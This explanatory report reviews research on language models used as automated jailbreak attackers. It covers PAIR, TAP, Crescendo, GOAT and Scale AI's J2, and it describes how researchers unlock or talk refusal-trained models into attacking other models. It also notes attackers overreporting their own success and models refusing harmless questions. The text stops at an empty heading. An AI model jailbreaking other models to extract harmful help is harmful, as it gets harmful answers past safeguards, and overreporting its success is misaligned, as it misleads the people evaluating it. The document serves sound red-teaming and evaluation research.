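# Frontier and reasoning models as automated jailbreak attackers

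## Background: attackers, targets, judges and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. In 2023 researchers began using a second language model to write jailbreaks and retry after failures without human guidance. By 2025 that second model could be a leading commercial system or one trained to reason at length. Developers and outside testers use these attacks for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that someone can fix it, but people who want harmful answers can use the same tools.

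### Refusal training

After its first and largest round of training, a language model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. It learns to refuse in later training. In the simplest version, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, mixes the pairs into a larger set of ordinary questions and answers, and trains the model to imitate the whole set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on experiments from 2023, reports that making these pairs about 5% of the training set is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

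Developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards the kind of answers that people rate highly. They may also use adversarial training, which *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes as developers creating their own attacks and then training the model to refuse them. A good automated attacker is therefore also useful to developers defending a model.

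Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests, and the sorting depends heavily on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same pyrotechnic data in two phrasings, and it answered one in full and refused the other. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace the opposite failure, refusal of harmless questions, to a similar cause. The model learns to refuse in response to cues in its training examples, and some of those cues are harmless.

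For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training from the request to the answer. The training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues found that this improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. The model is still trained to withhold some help, and nobody has a version of that training that works in every case. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three small open models and warn against treating any of the methods as a reliable defence. In a survey covering 116 attacks, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that current models refuse plain harmful requests more often than their predecessors did, but that this doesn't make them robust to constructed attacks.

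### The attack loop

The basic design for automating such attacks is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It has three parts. The attacker model writes messages, the target model is the one under attack, and the judge is a model or classifier that decides whether the target's answer counts as a jailbreak. For each harmful request the loop runs like this:

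1. The attacker model, whose instructions name the request, writes a candidate message.
2. The target model answers it.
3. The judge scores the message and answer together.
4. If the score is a failure, the message, answer and score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new candidate.

The loop stops at the first success or when it reaches the query limit. The attacker model keeps the full record of earlier attempts, while the target sees only the current message. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate streams of up to three rounds each, for at most 90 queries per request. They chose many short streams because most successes came in the first or second round and very long runs became repetitive. Much of PAIR's strength therefore seems to have come from starting over rather than from refining earlier attempts.

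The main attacker was Mixtral, an open-weight model with little safety training. In tests on 100 harmful requests, it succeeded on 88% against Vicuna-13B, a lightly safeguarded open model, 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and 0% against Claude 2. An attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost about three cents.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In their method, TAP, the attacker model writes four variations of each surviving message. An evaluator model throws out those that have drifted from the original request before the target ever receives them, and after the target has answered the rest, it keeps the ten highest-scoring attempts for the next round. The process runs for up to ten rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods with the same attacker, judge and 50 requests:

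| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

Branching and the off-topic filter both contribute to TAP's results. Against GPT-4 Turbo, removing branching cut its success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing the filter cut it to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries. Some of TAP's lead on Claude 3 Opus may just come from a higher query limit. PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama 2 without a single success, so 60 was apparently its maximum in this comparison, and TAP used almost twice that on Claude 3 Opus. All these targets are long out of date, so the table is better evidence about the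 two methods than about any model now in use.

PAIR and TAP are single-turn attacks. The attacker may make many attempts, but each message starts a new conversation with the target and must succeed without earlier context. In a multi-turn attack, such as Crescendo, which several later studies use, the attacker continues one conversation, so the target's earlier replies become part of the context for its next one.

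Both methods also need only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and read outputs. They can therefore attack a closed commercial model through the same interface its customers use. White-box access adds the model's weights, which let the attacker compute gradients that show how small changes to the input would shift the output. The best-known white-box attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses gradients to search for a string of characters to attach to a request. In tests by Chao and colleagues, GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna, while PAIR averaged ten queries per success. GCG's strings also tend to look like gibberish, while attacker models write ordinary prose. A filter for improbable text cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

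### HarmBench

Comparing attacks requires a common set of harmful requests. Several studies take theirs from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), which contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Of the text behaviours, 200 are "standard", meaning self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 depend on a supplied passage of context. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the behaviours after condensing the usage policies of four AI companies, and they removed or altered requests that many people might make for harmless reasons.

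HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the target either did the harmful thing or clearly tried to, so malicious code that doesn't run still counts. This separates a model's willingness from its competence, which is sensible if the aim is to test refusals, but it makes a HarmBench score weak evidence of how much real help an attacker would have got. The judge for most of the requests is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for the purpose, and like any judge it makes mistakes.

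Their first tests ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. No attack worked well on every model, and no model resisted every attack. Within a model family, size made no difference to robustness, which suggests that robustness depends on training. They also trained a model to resist GCG. The attack's success rate was 5.9% on this model, compared with about 30% on the next most resistant one. The training helped less against PAIR and TAP, so hardening a target against one kind of attack evidently protects it only partly against another.

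### Attack success rate and the attempt budget

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge records a success. The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, because the rate usually counts requests rather than attacks. If 24 attempts at a request fail and the 25th works, the request counts as a success.

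Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on any single try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that 25 tries all fail is 0.95^25, or about 28%, so the chance of at least one success is about 72%. With ten tries it would be 40%, and with PAIR's full budget of 90 it would be 99%. Nothing about the attack or the target has changed between those figures. In general, for a success chance p per try and K tries, the figure is

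1 − (1 − p)^K

and it climbs quickly even when p is tiny. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that credited one attack with 89% on a Llama 2 model and GCG with 31%. The 89% came from up to 392 sampled answers per request and the 31% from one. At 392 tries, an attack with a 1% chance per try gets through 98% of the time.

The formula assumes, among other things, that all requests are equally hard, which is often untrue in real attacks. If half the requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but 25 tries yield a 46% success rate, and no number of tries can raise it above 50%. Researchers disagree about how success rates actually grow with the number of tries. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted a power law to them, while *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the data don't follow a clean power law.

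The other assumption is that the tries are independent. Resending the same message to a target that always gives the same answer achieves nothing, so *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that researchers report how many distinct answers their repeated tries produced. Tries are also not independent when an attacker revises after each failure, because later tries may improve on the first or keep repeating the same failed approach.

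Changing the attack budget can reverse which attack scores higher. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on Vicuna. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, while a fixed fictional template scored 32% with one. When each method was allowed five answers, the template scored 66% and the rewriting method 16%. They had also cut the rewriting method from five search streams to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of answers alone, and they ran the test only once, on 50 requests. Still, a swing this large is a reason to be wary of comparing success rates across papers.

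A fair baseline is to ask the plain question many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one judged success on 83% of them. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in the study they were re-examining had scored below 60% on that model. (Some of the 160 requests were barely harmful, which flatters the baseline.)

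Studies of attacker models usually allow many attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used the first 50 HarmBench requests, counted the best of up to 25 attempts, and kept the highest success rate among four attack methods for each pairing of attacker and target. Other success rates pool more results, counting a request as broken if any of many attempts, attackers or targets produced a success. Pooled rates are useful for judging whether a determined attacker could succeed somewhere, but they are a very weak measure of any one attacker's ability.

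### Reasoning models and hidden planning

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares systems with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. The system without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then defends that answer. The reasoning system considers "pencil" and "candle", rejects both as poor fits, and settles on "coffee bean".

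The target receives only the attacker model's finished messages. The attacker model can therefore work out why its last attempt failed and plan several turns ahead without exposing that reasoning to the target or to a filter monitoring the conversation. PAIR used a crude version of this, in which the attacker model writes a short assessment of how to improve on the last attempt before each new message, and the target never sees it. When Chao and colleagues removed this step, success against Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. The effect is small, but PAIR's streams last three rounds at most, and planning should help more in a long conversation. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) uses reasoning models as the attackers.

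Reasoning can also help the target. Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that targets are harder to jailbreak when they spend more computation on reasoning, and they note that more capable models are better at following safety rules and inferring what users intend. But each more capable model could also be used to attack the models already in use, which raises the question of whether attackers are improving faster than developers are hardening their targets.

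The other question is how far refusals distorted the evidence about what automated attackers could do. Models are often trained to refuse requests to jailbreak other models, and a model that refuses scores badly as an attacker however skilled it is. Early studies mostly worked around this by choosing attackers with little safety training, which were usually weaker models.

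## How attacker refusals shaped earlier studies

A small side experiment in the PAIR paper suggests that refusals can lower an attacker's score. Chao and colleagues kept the method, target, judge and query limit fixed and changed only the attacker model. Mixtral jailbroke the target on 88% of the 100 requests, Vicuna-13B on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three by their count, yet it needed nearly three times as many queries per success as Mixtral. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because it had safety training that the other two lacked, and because open models were easier to hold to PAIR's fixed output format. They didn't test these causes separately, so refusals may explain only part of the gap.

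To avoid attacker refusals, most researchers in 2023 and 2024 chose attackers with light safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues name Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B as typical choices. For TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues kept Vicuna-13B, PAIR's default attacker at the time, and used GPT-4, a much stronger model, to score the attempts. They also had WizardVicuna-30B-Uncensored write a second set of 123 harmful test requests.

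Not every strong model refused to act as an attacker. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) used GPT-4 as the attacker when they introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, though they warn that safety training can make an attacker model resist the task. Crescendo opens with an innocuous question and escalates over several turns. Each message looks fairly harmless on its own, which may be why GPT-4 did not refuse to write them.

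### Ways to get a willing attacker

The simplest option is an attacker model that never learned to refuse. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, used a "helpful-only" model at Meta. Its training included many borderline requests where the desired response was always to help, but no special training in red teaming. With up to ten conversations per request and five turns in each, it succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo.

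An attacker like this removes refusals from the experiment, but it makes the result hard to attribute. A high score could come from the method or from an unusually obliging attacker. Pavlova and colleagues dealt with this by giving Crescendo the same helpful-only model in place of GPT-4, and GOAT still did better on every target. (The five-turn limit probably helped GOAT, since Crescendo escalates slowly and originally had ten rounds.)

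Private attacker models also make studies hard to repeat. Russinovich and colleagues tried to reproduce a rival attack whose designers had used a private model to write malicious examples. The public model the designers suggested as a substitute produced nothing that worked, so the team had to use examples from another dataset.

Researchers can also unlock an open-weight model by training it a little further so that it stops refusing. Panfilov and colleagues did this to 22 models and sent each one plain harmful requests to check whether it had worked. They then measured the general ability of each unlocked model, because further training can damage a model and the ability score should describe the version used in the attacks.

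Unlocking gives the cleanest comparison of the available options because it puts weak and strong attackers on roughly equal footing, but it requires access to the weights. Panfilov and colleagues could therefore use closed models, including Gemini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several from OpenAI, only as targets. These were the most capable models in the study, so it leaves out the attackers people would most like to know about.

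A closed model has to be persuaded to act as an attacker. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) persuaded several leading models, although these attackers sometimes refused partway through. Persuasion allows frontier models to be included in the comparison, but it gives researchers less control over how willing each attacker is, because one model may be easier to persuade than another.

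The last option is to train a model specifically to attack. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker earns a higher reward the closer the target's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. Such training can raise both the attacker's willingness and its skill. The resulting score is useful for finding weaknesses in a target, but it is a poor measure of how well the original model could have attacked.

### Willingness and skill in one number

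The underlying difficulty is that an attack success rate mixes two things. Suppose an attacker produces a usable attack on a share w of its tries, and a usable attack works with probability s. Its success rate per try is then

p = w × s

An attacker model that agrees to 20% of attack requests and succeeds on half of those (w = 0.2, s = 0.5) scores 10% overall. A model that always agrees but succeeds only 10% of the time (w = 1, s = 0.1) gets the same score, even though the first model would score 50% if it never refused.

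A large attempt budget can hide an attacker's occasional refusals, but consistent refusals still make it look weak. If the reluctant model refuses at random and each try is independent, it breaks 93% of requests within 25 tries, and its refusals barely affect the final figure. If it always refuses the same 80% of requests, it can never break more than 20%, however many tries it has. Real attackers presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

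Attacks can also fail because the attacker model lacks skill. Pavlova and colleagues note that an attacker needs good reasoning as well as a willingness to take part, because its instructions are long and complicated. Some attacker models responded to the description of an attack strategy instead of using it on the target, which could look much like a refusal in an automated log.

Refusals by the judge model can also distort results. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade answers, and it sometimes refused to record a success, on the grounds that doing so would break its safety rules, even when its own output stated that the target had completed the harmful task. They added a second judge to catch these cases. Without it, they would have undercounted successful attacks.

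Refusals can also distort the tests that developers run. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers measure a model's attacking ability before releasing it. If the model refused during such a test, it would get a low score that understated what it could do once a user found a way around the refusals.

### Did early studies make targets look too safe?

If the best attackers refused and researchers used weaker ones, early success rates should have understated how vulnerable the targets were. Some evidence for this comes from human attackers, who don't refuse as models do. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat interface, using 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people worked independently on each request, for at most 30 minutes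 each, and a jailbreak counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o confirmed it.

They also ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three defences with public weights. The "any automated attack" row below pools all six.

| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any automated attack | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
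| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | not reported separately here |

CYGNET is a closed system, so its automated figures, including 0% for GCG, come from its developers' own tests and aren't directly comparable with the human result. Against the other defenses, people succeeded more often than the pooled automated attacks, by 20 to 65 percentage points.

In this study, human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against LAT and CYGNET, where automated attacks had single-digit success rates. The study is usually summarised by this result, but it doesn't hold for RR, where people reached 52%, or for DERTA, where every automated attack had a double-digit success rate. Still, anyone who had relied on the automated rates for RR or LAT would have badly misjudged how well those defences held up.

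It's much less clear that attacker refusals were to blame. GCG has no attacker model that could refuse, yet it did worse than PAIR on both RR and LAT. Conversation length is a more obvious explanation. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn, while the automated attacks all used a single turn. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because its code wasn't yet public.

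The budgets differed as well. People had a time limit but no query limit, and they could choose among three randomness settings. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison. The study is good evidence that single-turn automated tests understated vulnerability, but it only weakly supports any explanation of why they did.

Crescendo offers a second test of the claim. When Panfilov and colleagues ran it with unlocked open models and the same query budget as PAIR and TAP, it did worse than both overall but better on the more robust targets. They attribute its original success to its highly capable GPT-4 attacker. If they're right, studies with weaker attackers substantially underestimated how well such attacks can work.

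Russinovich and colleagues also gave GPT-4 to the rival methods that needed an attacker model, including PAIR. Against GPT-4 as the target, Crescendo succeeded on 56% of runs on average and PAIR on 40%. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 83% and 33%. A better attacker may have raised Crescendo's scores, but it can't by itself explain Crescendo's lead over PAIR.

GPT-4 may have been more willing to act as the attacker in Crescendo, which asks it for a series of innocent-looking questions, than in PAIR, which asks it for openly manipulative messages. There is weak evidence for this. With GPT-4 as the attacker and ten runs per request, PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 76% of 50 requests. Mehrotra and colleagues had got 60% on the same requests with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and fewer tries, so the gain was modest for a far more capable attacker. However, the judges and possibly the versions of GPT-4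 differed, and neither study measured how often the attacker held back.

The claim is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the early studies don't show its size. The PAIR side experiment is the closest to a fair test, but it used an easy target and couldn't separate refusals from formatting problems. Panfilov and colleagues later found better support: with refusals removed, success rises with the attacker's general ability.

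### Attackers that still refuse

Attacker refusals remain a problem. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) describe a multi-turn attack that plans ahead, stores tactics that worked, and returns to a promising point in a conversation after a failure. They tried several attacker models, and only the Qwen-3 family consistently complied across all 100 requests.

Llama-3.3-70B was one of the models that did not always produce a usable attack. Rahman and colleagues report its completion rate, the share of requests for which it did. Its success rate can't exceed this figure, because it can't succeed on a request it never attacks. The table compares its completion rate with the average success rate of their full method using Qwen-3 attackers.

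| Target | Llama-3.3-70B: usable attack produced | Qwen-3 attackers: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 65% |

Someone who tested these targets with Llama alone would have concluded that they were fairly safe. Llama's larger size did not help it. The smallest Qwen-3 attacker has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Llama's 70 billion, and it averaged 65% across the targets.

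Rahman and colleagues saw attackers refuse in two ways. Sometimes the attacker refused openly, which broke the pipeline because the reply lacked the fields the software required. At other times it returned a correctly formatted reply that contained no attack.

An attacker's refusal distorts measurement more when it is a well-formed reply than when it causes a crash, because a crash is easy to notice. A harmless message in the right format can go straight to the target, which answers it harmlessly, and the judge then records a failed attack. Unless someone reads the transcripts, the attacker's refusal counts as evidence that the target is robust.

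Reporting the completion rate next to the success rate would reveal much of this, but readers still couldn't recover the attacker's skill by dividing the success rate by the completion rate. Rahman and colleagues found that even the attacks Llama completed were typically weak, because it tended to refuse the stronger ones. In the terms used above, a low w also lowers s.

They consider the shortage of willing attackers the most significant limit on how far their results generalise. Their figures show what a compliant attacker of a given size can do, but a more capable or differently trained attacker might behave quite differently. Varying the attacker and measuring both completion and success would address this directly, but they left that experiment for later work.

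### Should models refuse red-team work?

A model has reason to refuse to jailbreak another model because the jailbreak is a route to harmful help. Kritz and colleagues point out that if a model refuses requests to jailbreak less reliably than it refuses harmful requests, people can persuade it to attack another model and then collect the harmful answer from that target. Automation makes this worse because one attacker model that complies can work through hundreds of requests without anyone who knows how to write a jailbreak.

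Defenders need that automation too. Li and colleagues say human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than current automated attacks. In their study, one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each of the 240 requests could take 120 hours for a single defence, not counting second attempts or reviews. Developers can't easily use human red teaming to retest every new version of a model.

Refusals also hinder some testers more than others. Meta's researchers had access to a helpful-only model. A person who wants to misuse an attacker model can unlock an open one or look for one that complies. Rahman and colleagues considered unlocking a model but decided against it, partly because they lacked time and resources and partly because they thought it too sensitive to do outside a controlled setting. At least in this case, refusals constrained researchers in a way they wouldn't have constrained someone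 less careful.

How much protection refusals provide depends on how well the models that don't refuse can attack. Pavlova and colleagues defend publishing GOAT by arguing that it adds no danger beyond existing attacks and open models without safeguards. That argument is strongest when the freely available attackers are about as good as the restricted ones. If attacking skill grows with general ability, as Panfilov and colleagues found, then refusals by the most capable closed models keep a valuable capability from outside testers as well as from people who would misuse it.

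Rahman and colleagues want controlled infrastructure that would let researchers probe frontier systems under access restrictions, without spreading offensive tools widely. Their own release is more open than this, since it includes their code and library of tactics. Li and colleagues worked under a narrower arrangement, with permission to attack CYGNET from its developer, Gray Swan AI. Before publishing their dataset, they removed the models' answers and any jailbreaks that might contain sensitive information.

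Testers who have permission to attack a target still need an attacker model that doesn't refuse red-team work. A developer would have to give approved testers such a version of its model. They could then run the model with and without its refusals, on the same targets and with the same budget, a comparison the early studies lacked.

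## Experiments with frontier models persuaded to attack

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests AI models, published the best-known experiment with persuaded attackers, *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, in two versions. In both, a person talks a refusal-trained model into helping with red teaming, and that model then attacks other models on its own. Kritz and colleagues call it a J2 attacker, after the paper's title. In February 2025 they tested models from 2024. In May they added newer attackers, several of them reasoning models, and changed the final judge.

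### From one conversation to an automated attacker

The persuasion takes one human-written conversation, which the researchers reuse for every harmful request. The same conversation worked on nearly every closed model they tried. Once the model is willing, a program runs it through a cycle with three stages:

1. **Planning.** The attacker model receives a harmful request and a general strategy, and writes a plan that the target never sees.
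2. **Attack.** It talks to the target for a set number of turns.
3. **Debrief.** GPT-4o decides whether the conversation succeeded and gives a reason. The attacker model then works out what it could do better.

A success ends the process. After a failure, the plan, conversation and debrief stay in the attacker's context for the next cycle, so the attacker can use what it has seen of the target. The attacker's weights never change. If the attacker runs out of cycles, the program clears the failed cycles and starts again with a new strategy. GOAT, the Meta method, keeps no record of earlier attempts in the attacker's context.

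Kritz and colleagues used nine strategies from experienced red teamers, some open-ended and some very specific. A J2 model working as a chatbot helped write several of them. Letting the attacker choose from all nine worked less well than going through them one at a time.

During the attack stage, the target receives everything the attacker model writes. A non-reasoning model therefore has to do its thinking before the attack starts, and it sometimes includes notes to itself in its messages to the target. In one published transcript, Sonnet-3.5 began a message with a note about staying in character. A reasoning model can also think privately between turns.

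The attackers originally judged their own success, but they overreported it, so GPT-4o replaced them as judge. To count in the February results, a jailbreak also needed the top score from a second judge, taken from an earlier attack called ActorAttack. The attacker never saw this judge's instructions or scores, so it couldn't learn to tailor its attacks to them.

With nine strategies and ten cycles for each, an attacker could hold up to 90 conversations with the target about a single request. Gemini-1.5-pro had three turns per conversation and Sonnet-3.5 had six, so their limits were 270 and 540 messages. If the conversations were independent, a 3% chance of success in each would give a score of about 94%, though in fact the attackers could learn from failure.

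### The February results

Kritz and colleagues chose their attackers by testing five candidates on the first 50 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the target. Gemini-1.5-pro and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Sonnet-3.5 succeeded on almost all 50. The other three did much worse, so only these two went on to the full test of 200 standard requests. The last row below pools their results.

| Attacker | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-pro | Llama-3.1-405B | Sonnet-3.5 |
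|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 93.0% | 91.0% | 96.5% | 24.0% |
| Sonnet-3.5 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 14.5% |
| Either | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 29.5% |

The February version's results table gives the GPT-4o figures as 93.0% for Gemini and 91.0% for Sonnet-3.5, but its abstract and the summary that Kritz and colleagues published on Scale AI's website swap them. The table is probably right, because the comparison with human red teamers also gives 93.0% for Gemini. The difference is only four requests out of 200, so the discrepancy matters little.

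The final 200 requests included the 50 used to choose and tune the attackers. This overlap may have slightly inflated the scores against GPT-4o, which was the target in both stages. It can't explain the equally high scores against Llama and Gemini, which weren't targets during tuning.

Sonnet-3.5 is the exception. Kritz and colleagues suggest that the reason may be Anthropic's safety training, which uses Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns partly from feedback based on written principles. They didn't test this explanation, and Sonnet-3.5 differed from the other targets in many other ways. Their claim that the two attackers together broke almost every request on every target is wrong for Sonnet-3.5, where the pooled success rate was 29.5%.

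The researchers take the higher pooled rates as a sign that different models bring different attacking skills. Against Sonnet-3.5, Gemini succeeded on 48 requests and the Sonnet-3.5 attacker on 29, including 11 that Gemini had missed, for a combined 59. But pooling also doubles the number of attempts, and a second run of Gemini would probably have succeeded on some new requests too. Showing that variety was responsible would require comparing the pair with two runs of the same attacker.

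### J2 against people and algorithms

Six Scale AI employees, each with experience attacking several leading models, provided the human baseline. Up to three of them tried each of the 200 requests on GPT-4o, with 30 minutes each, and together they succeeded on 98% of the requests. The attempts could take up to 300 hours in total, not counting the time needed to check the results.

Gemini's 93.0% is close to the human figure, but language models, including GPT-4o, checked Gemini's jailbreaks, while human red teamers checked the human ones because Kritz and colleagues found GPT-4o less reliable than their own staff. The true gap could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than five points.

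GPT-4o was also too easy a target to distinguish good attackers from very good ones. A better test is RR, one of the defended Llama models from Li and colleagues' study. The Gemini J2 attacker succeeded on 32.5% of requests against RR, compared with 8.3% for the study's pooled automated attacks and 51.7% for its human attackers, though the budgets and judges differed. Cascade, an algorithm from the testing company Haize Labs, reached 83.3%.

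Something similar happened with Sonnet-3.5. The table compares the better J2 attacker with results Kritz and colleagues collected from other researchers. Best-of-N resends many random variations of a request, while CodeAttack and Bijection change the request's form. ActorAttack, like J2, uses a language model to conduct a conversation.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Sonnet-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 12.5% | 3.0% |
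| PAIR | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| CodeAttack | 70.5% | 39.5% |
| Bijection | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| ActorAttack | 84.5% | 66.5% |
| Best-of-N | 88.7% | 78.0% |
| J2 (Gemini-1.5-pro) | 93.0% | 24.0% |

J2 had the highest score on GPT-4o but one of the lower scores on Sonnet-3.5. Kritz and colleagues conclude that attacker models can nearly match people against weak safeguards, while algorithms do better against strong ones. The conclusion about strong safeguards seems too general, because ActorAttack also relies on a language model and reached 66.5% on Sonnet-3.5. J2's low score there may reflect its particular set-up more than a limit of attacker models.

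The scores in the Sonnet-3.5 column are also hard to compare. J2 attacked the October 2024 version, but ActorAttack's paper first appeared shortly before Anthropic released that version, so its score may well be for the June version. The same could be true of other rows. The Best-of-N and Bijection scores come from a subset of 159 requests. These differences don't make J2 look strong against Sonnet-3.5, but they make the size of its deficit uncertain.

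In their website summary, Kritz and colleagues defend J2 by saying that algorithmic attacks need access to a model's internal workings. That is true of GCG but not of Best-of-N. At the time, some black-box attacks apparently worked much better against Sonnet-3.5 than a J2 attacker did.

### The May results

By May the attackers included OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini-2.5-pro and Anthropic's Sonnet-3.7. Sonnet-3.7 reached 97.5% against GPT-4o, a result Kritz and colleagues describe as matching expert red teamers. The highest score of any J2 attacker against Sonnet-3.5 was o3's 60.5%.

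The final judge changed between the February and May versions, so the rise from 24.0% to 60.5% doesn't establish that attackers more than doubled their success. Kritz and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o3 as the final judge because they found that GPT-4o agreed less well with human graders. They also revised the judge's instructions to exclude harm that depends on fictional elements with no real equivalent, and to require a low score for code that someone could merely misuse.

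As worded, these rules should make the judge stricter, in which case the rise from 24.0% to 60.5% would understate the improvement. But o3 may give the top score more readily than GPT-4o, which would inflate the rise. The simplest way to find out would be to regrade the February conversations with the May judge.

The two results also differ in other ways. The 60.5% is the best result from a larger group of attackers, and the best of many will tend to beat the best of two even if the typical attacker is no better. Kritz and colleagues also chose the number of turns for o3 separately, after preliminary experiments. A jump this large probably reflects some improvement in the attackers, but the two headline figures don't measure how much.

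Comparisons within the May version are more reliable, because the same judge graded every attacker. Reasoning models generally did better in that version. Against o4-mini, a more recent target, o3 again did best, with Gemini-2.5-pro close behind. This is decent evidence that the newer models were better at attacking.

These results are weaker evidence that attackers were outpacing targets. Sonnet-3.5 dated from October 2024 and GPT-4o was older, so the main results come from 2025 attackers tested against 2024 targets. Kritz and colleagues expect general ability to help both attackers and targets.

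### Learning from failed attempts

In February, Kritz and colleagues wrote that a J2 attacker's first cycle usually ends without a jailbreak, and in May they reported that no attacker succeeded in its first cycle. In the early test on 50 requests, most attackers needed at least six cycles per strategy to be of any use. A test limited to one or two cycles would have made models look harmless even though they later succeeded on over 90% of requests.

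Reasoning models improved faster from one cycle to the next. This fits the design, since in each debrief the attacker has to work out why an attempt failed and what to change, which reasoning training should help with. Several of the reasoning models were also newer and generally more capable than the February attackers, which may account for part of their lead. Reasoning alone isn't sufficient, since DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, failed as a J2 attacker.

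An attacker may do better with more cycles because it learns from its failures, or because it has more chances to get lucky. One way to tell would be to run the same number of cycles with the earlier failures deleted from the attacker's context. If the scores stayed the same, the attacker would have learned nothing from those failures. Reasoning models and other models got the same number of chances, so the difference between them is some evidence of real learning.

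Longer conversations helped the attackers only up to a point. In February Kritz and colleagues tested attacks of one, three, six and ten turns. Gemini-1.5-pro did best with three and Sonnet-3.5 with six, and both got worse after that. In the logs they saw what they call goal drift, in which the attacker gradually loses sight of the harmful request and chats with the target about something irrelevant. Gemini did better when it asked fairly directly, and Sonnet-3.5 when it spread the attack over more turns.

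In May, o3 had only two turns per conversation, yet it still got the best result against Sonnet-3.5. That is a little surprising if reasoning helps mainly by letting a model plan a long conversation. For o3, at least, the benefit seems to have come more from planning each attempt and learning between attempts. However, the set-up wasn't equally well tuned for every attacker, because Sonnet-3.7 and Gemini-2.5-pro used their predecessors' turn counts and might have done better with others.

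Human advice still helped attackers in the May experiments, where they could use their own strategies or ones written by the red teamers. The human strategies helped most against Sonnet-3.5, the harder target. They also made a large difference to Sonnet-3.7's attacks on o4-mini, which surprised Kritz and colleagues. Against GPT-4o, a strong attacker could manage with its own strategies. On harder targets, the people who wrote the strategies probably deserve part of the credit for a J2 score.

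### Refusal, regret and excess

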